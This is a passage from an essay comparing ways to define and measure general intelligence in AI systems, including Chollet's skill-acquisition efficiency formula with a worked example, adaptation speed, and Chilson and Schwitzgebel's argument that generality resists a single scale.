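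Few useful words work like this. A general hospital does not treat every possible illness, and a general-purpose computer cannot run a program that exceeds its memory. In both cases "general" means broader than something else, such as an eye clinic or a pocket calculator. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that a research goal needs more exact language than a hospital does. That is a good reason to state the range of tasks, but their classification of definitions already does so, and researchers can use it without giving up the word "general".

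Sceptics avoid the problem when they mean "uneven" or "confined". They might claim that one system will fold proteins less well than a specialist, or that a transformer trained only on linear rules will fail on another kind of function. A test could show either claim to be false, and accepting that every learner is biased does not commit anyone to either.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet replaces the choice between "specialised" and "general" with a scale. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks. The definition has the following form:

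$$I=\underset{T\in\text{scope}}{\operatorname{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}\Pr(C)\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

T is a task, θ_T is the skill level required, and ω_T is the value the person measuring places on reaching that level. C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and Pr(C) is its probability. A system that sometimes fails to reach the level gets a lower score.

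The terms in the fraction compare the system with the shortest program that performs the task at the required level. The priors, P, are the share of that program's information that the system contains from the start. The experience, E, is the relevant new information the system receives during training, on the same scale. The generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share that would still be missing given both the initial system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

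Suppose that this shortest program is 1,000 bits long, and that two systems both learn the task every time.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information at the start (P) | 100 bits | 700 bits |
| Relevant information from training (E) | 400 bits | 200 bits |
| Still missing from what training alone requires (GD) | 500 bits | 100 bits |
| GD / (P + E) | 1.00 | 0.11 |

System B needs half as much experience as System A, but A scores nine times higher because it starts with so little prior knowledge. Prior knowledge counts against B twice, since it raises P and reduces the remaining difficulty. A chess engine that starts with a complete playing program scores zero for learning chess, however well it plays, because it has no difficulty left to overcome.

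B would rank first on adaptation speed, the measure Goldfeder and colleagues prefer, if speed means the amount of experience needed. Chollet mentions that his measure could also include efficiency in time, energy, computation and risk, so the two proposals are partly compatible. The main difference is that speed alone does not discount what the system already knew.

The better measure depends on the purpose. A hospital that needs a working system by next month should choose B, wherever its advantage came from. Someone predicting how a system will perform on tasks unlike those in its training would learn more from Chollet's measure. Speed alone is also easier to inflate, because developers can train a system beforehand on tasks similar to the test.

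The two sides also disagree about the role of humans. Chollet thinks human tasks are the only scope anyone can meaningfully assess at present, and that researchers should compare progress with human intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reject that limit but leave the value of a task undefined, whereas Chollet includes it in the formula as ω_T. He admits that the values are subjective, but anyone who uses the formula has to state them.

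Chollet's measure is hard to apply in practice. No general method can find the length of the shortest program for a task, so researchers can only approximate it. Chollet recommends comparing systems that have similar prior knowledge and can learn the same tasks, then counting how much experience each needs to reach the same level of skill. Companies rarely publish enough about their training data for anyone to check whether their systems have similar prior knowledge.

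Chollet wants to control for knowledge about objects and the world, but he regards innate assumptions about *how to learn* as part of intelligence. He concedes that the line between them is subjective, and meta-learning makes it harder to draw because a meta-trained network holds both in the same weights. In the small transformers that learned Markov chains, researchers could separate a circuit that counts transitions from one that recalls stored chains, but nobody has done this for everything a large language model knows.

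Even a perfect version of the measure might not capture everything people mean by intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that such a broad notion reduces to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet does not claim to have found the one true definition.

### Whether generality fits on one scale

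In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept that generality is a matter of degree but deny that a single number can measure it. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and they think any way of listing and weighting them would be partly arbitrary. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while another about as plausible gives a very different score.

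Suppose there are three kinds of task, and a person scores 60 on each, while a chess engine scores 100 on one and 0 on the others. The engine has the higher weighted average only if its kind of task gets more than 60% of the weight, so the person ranks as more general under nearly every sensible weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard.

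Suppose one broad system scores 80, 40 and 60 on three kinds of task, and another scores 50, 80 and 60. With equal weights, the second leads by about 63 to 60. If the first kind of task counts for half and the others for a quarter each, the first system leads by 65 to 60. Which system is more general therefore depends on how much each kind of task counts. Majumdar's definition of generality makes this choice explicit by requiring a stated distribution of tasks, but it does not make any one choice correct.

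The problem affects both Chollet's measure, which averages over tasks, and the measure Goldfeder and colleagues propose, which is adaptation speed. It also weakens the idea that AI must pass from narrow to human-level to superhuman intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", combining superhuman abilities and surprising weaknesses in a way that is unfamiliar in people.

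Changes to a picture that no person would notice can make an image classifier give an absurd label. Experiments have found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the image that people cannot see, so these errors don't prove, as critics have claimed, that a classifier has learned nothing real. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. A bizarre mistake shows that a system's abilities are uneven, but it takes more evidence to show that they are limited to a narrow range of tasks.

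Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same caution to success. A high IQ score may go with broader abilities in humans, but that correlation is not guaranteed to hold in a machine. They agree with the sceptics that evolution prepared humans for some tasks and not others. Yet they conclude that all intelligences are narrow in some ways and general to some degree, with no sharp break between the two.
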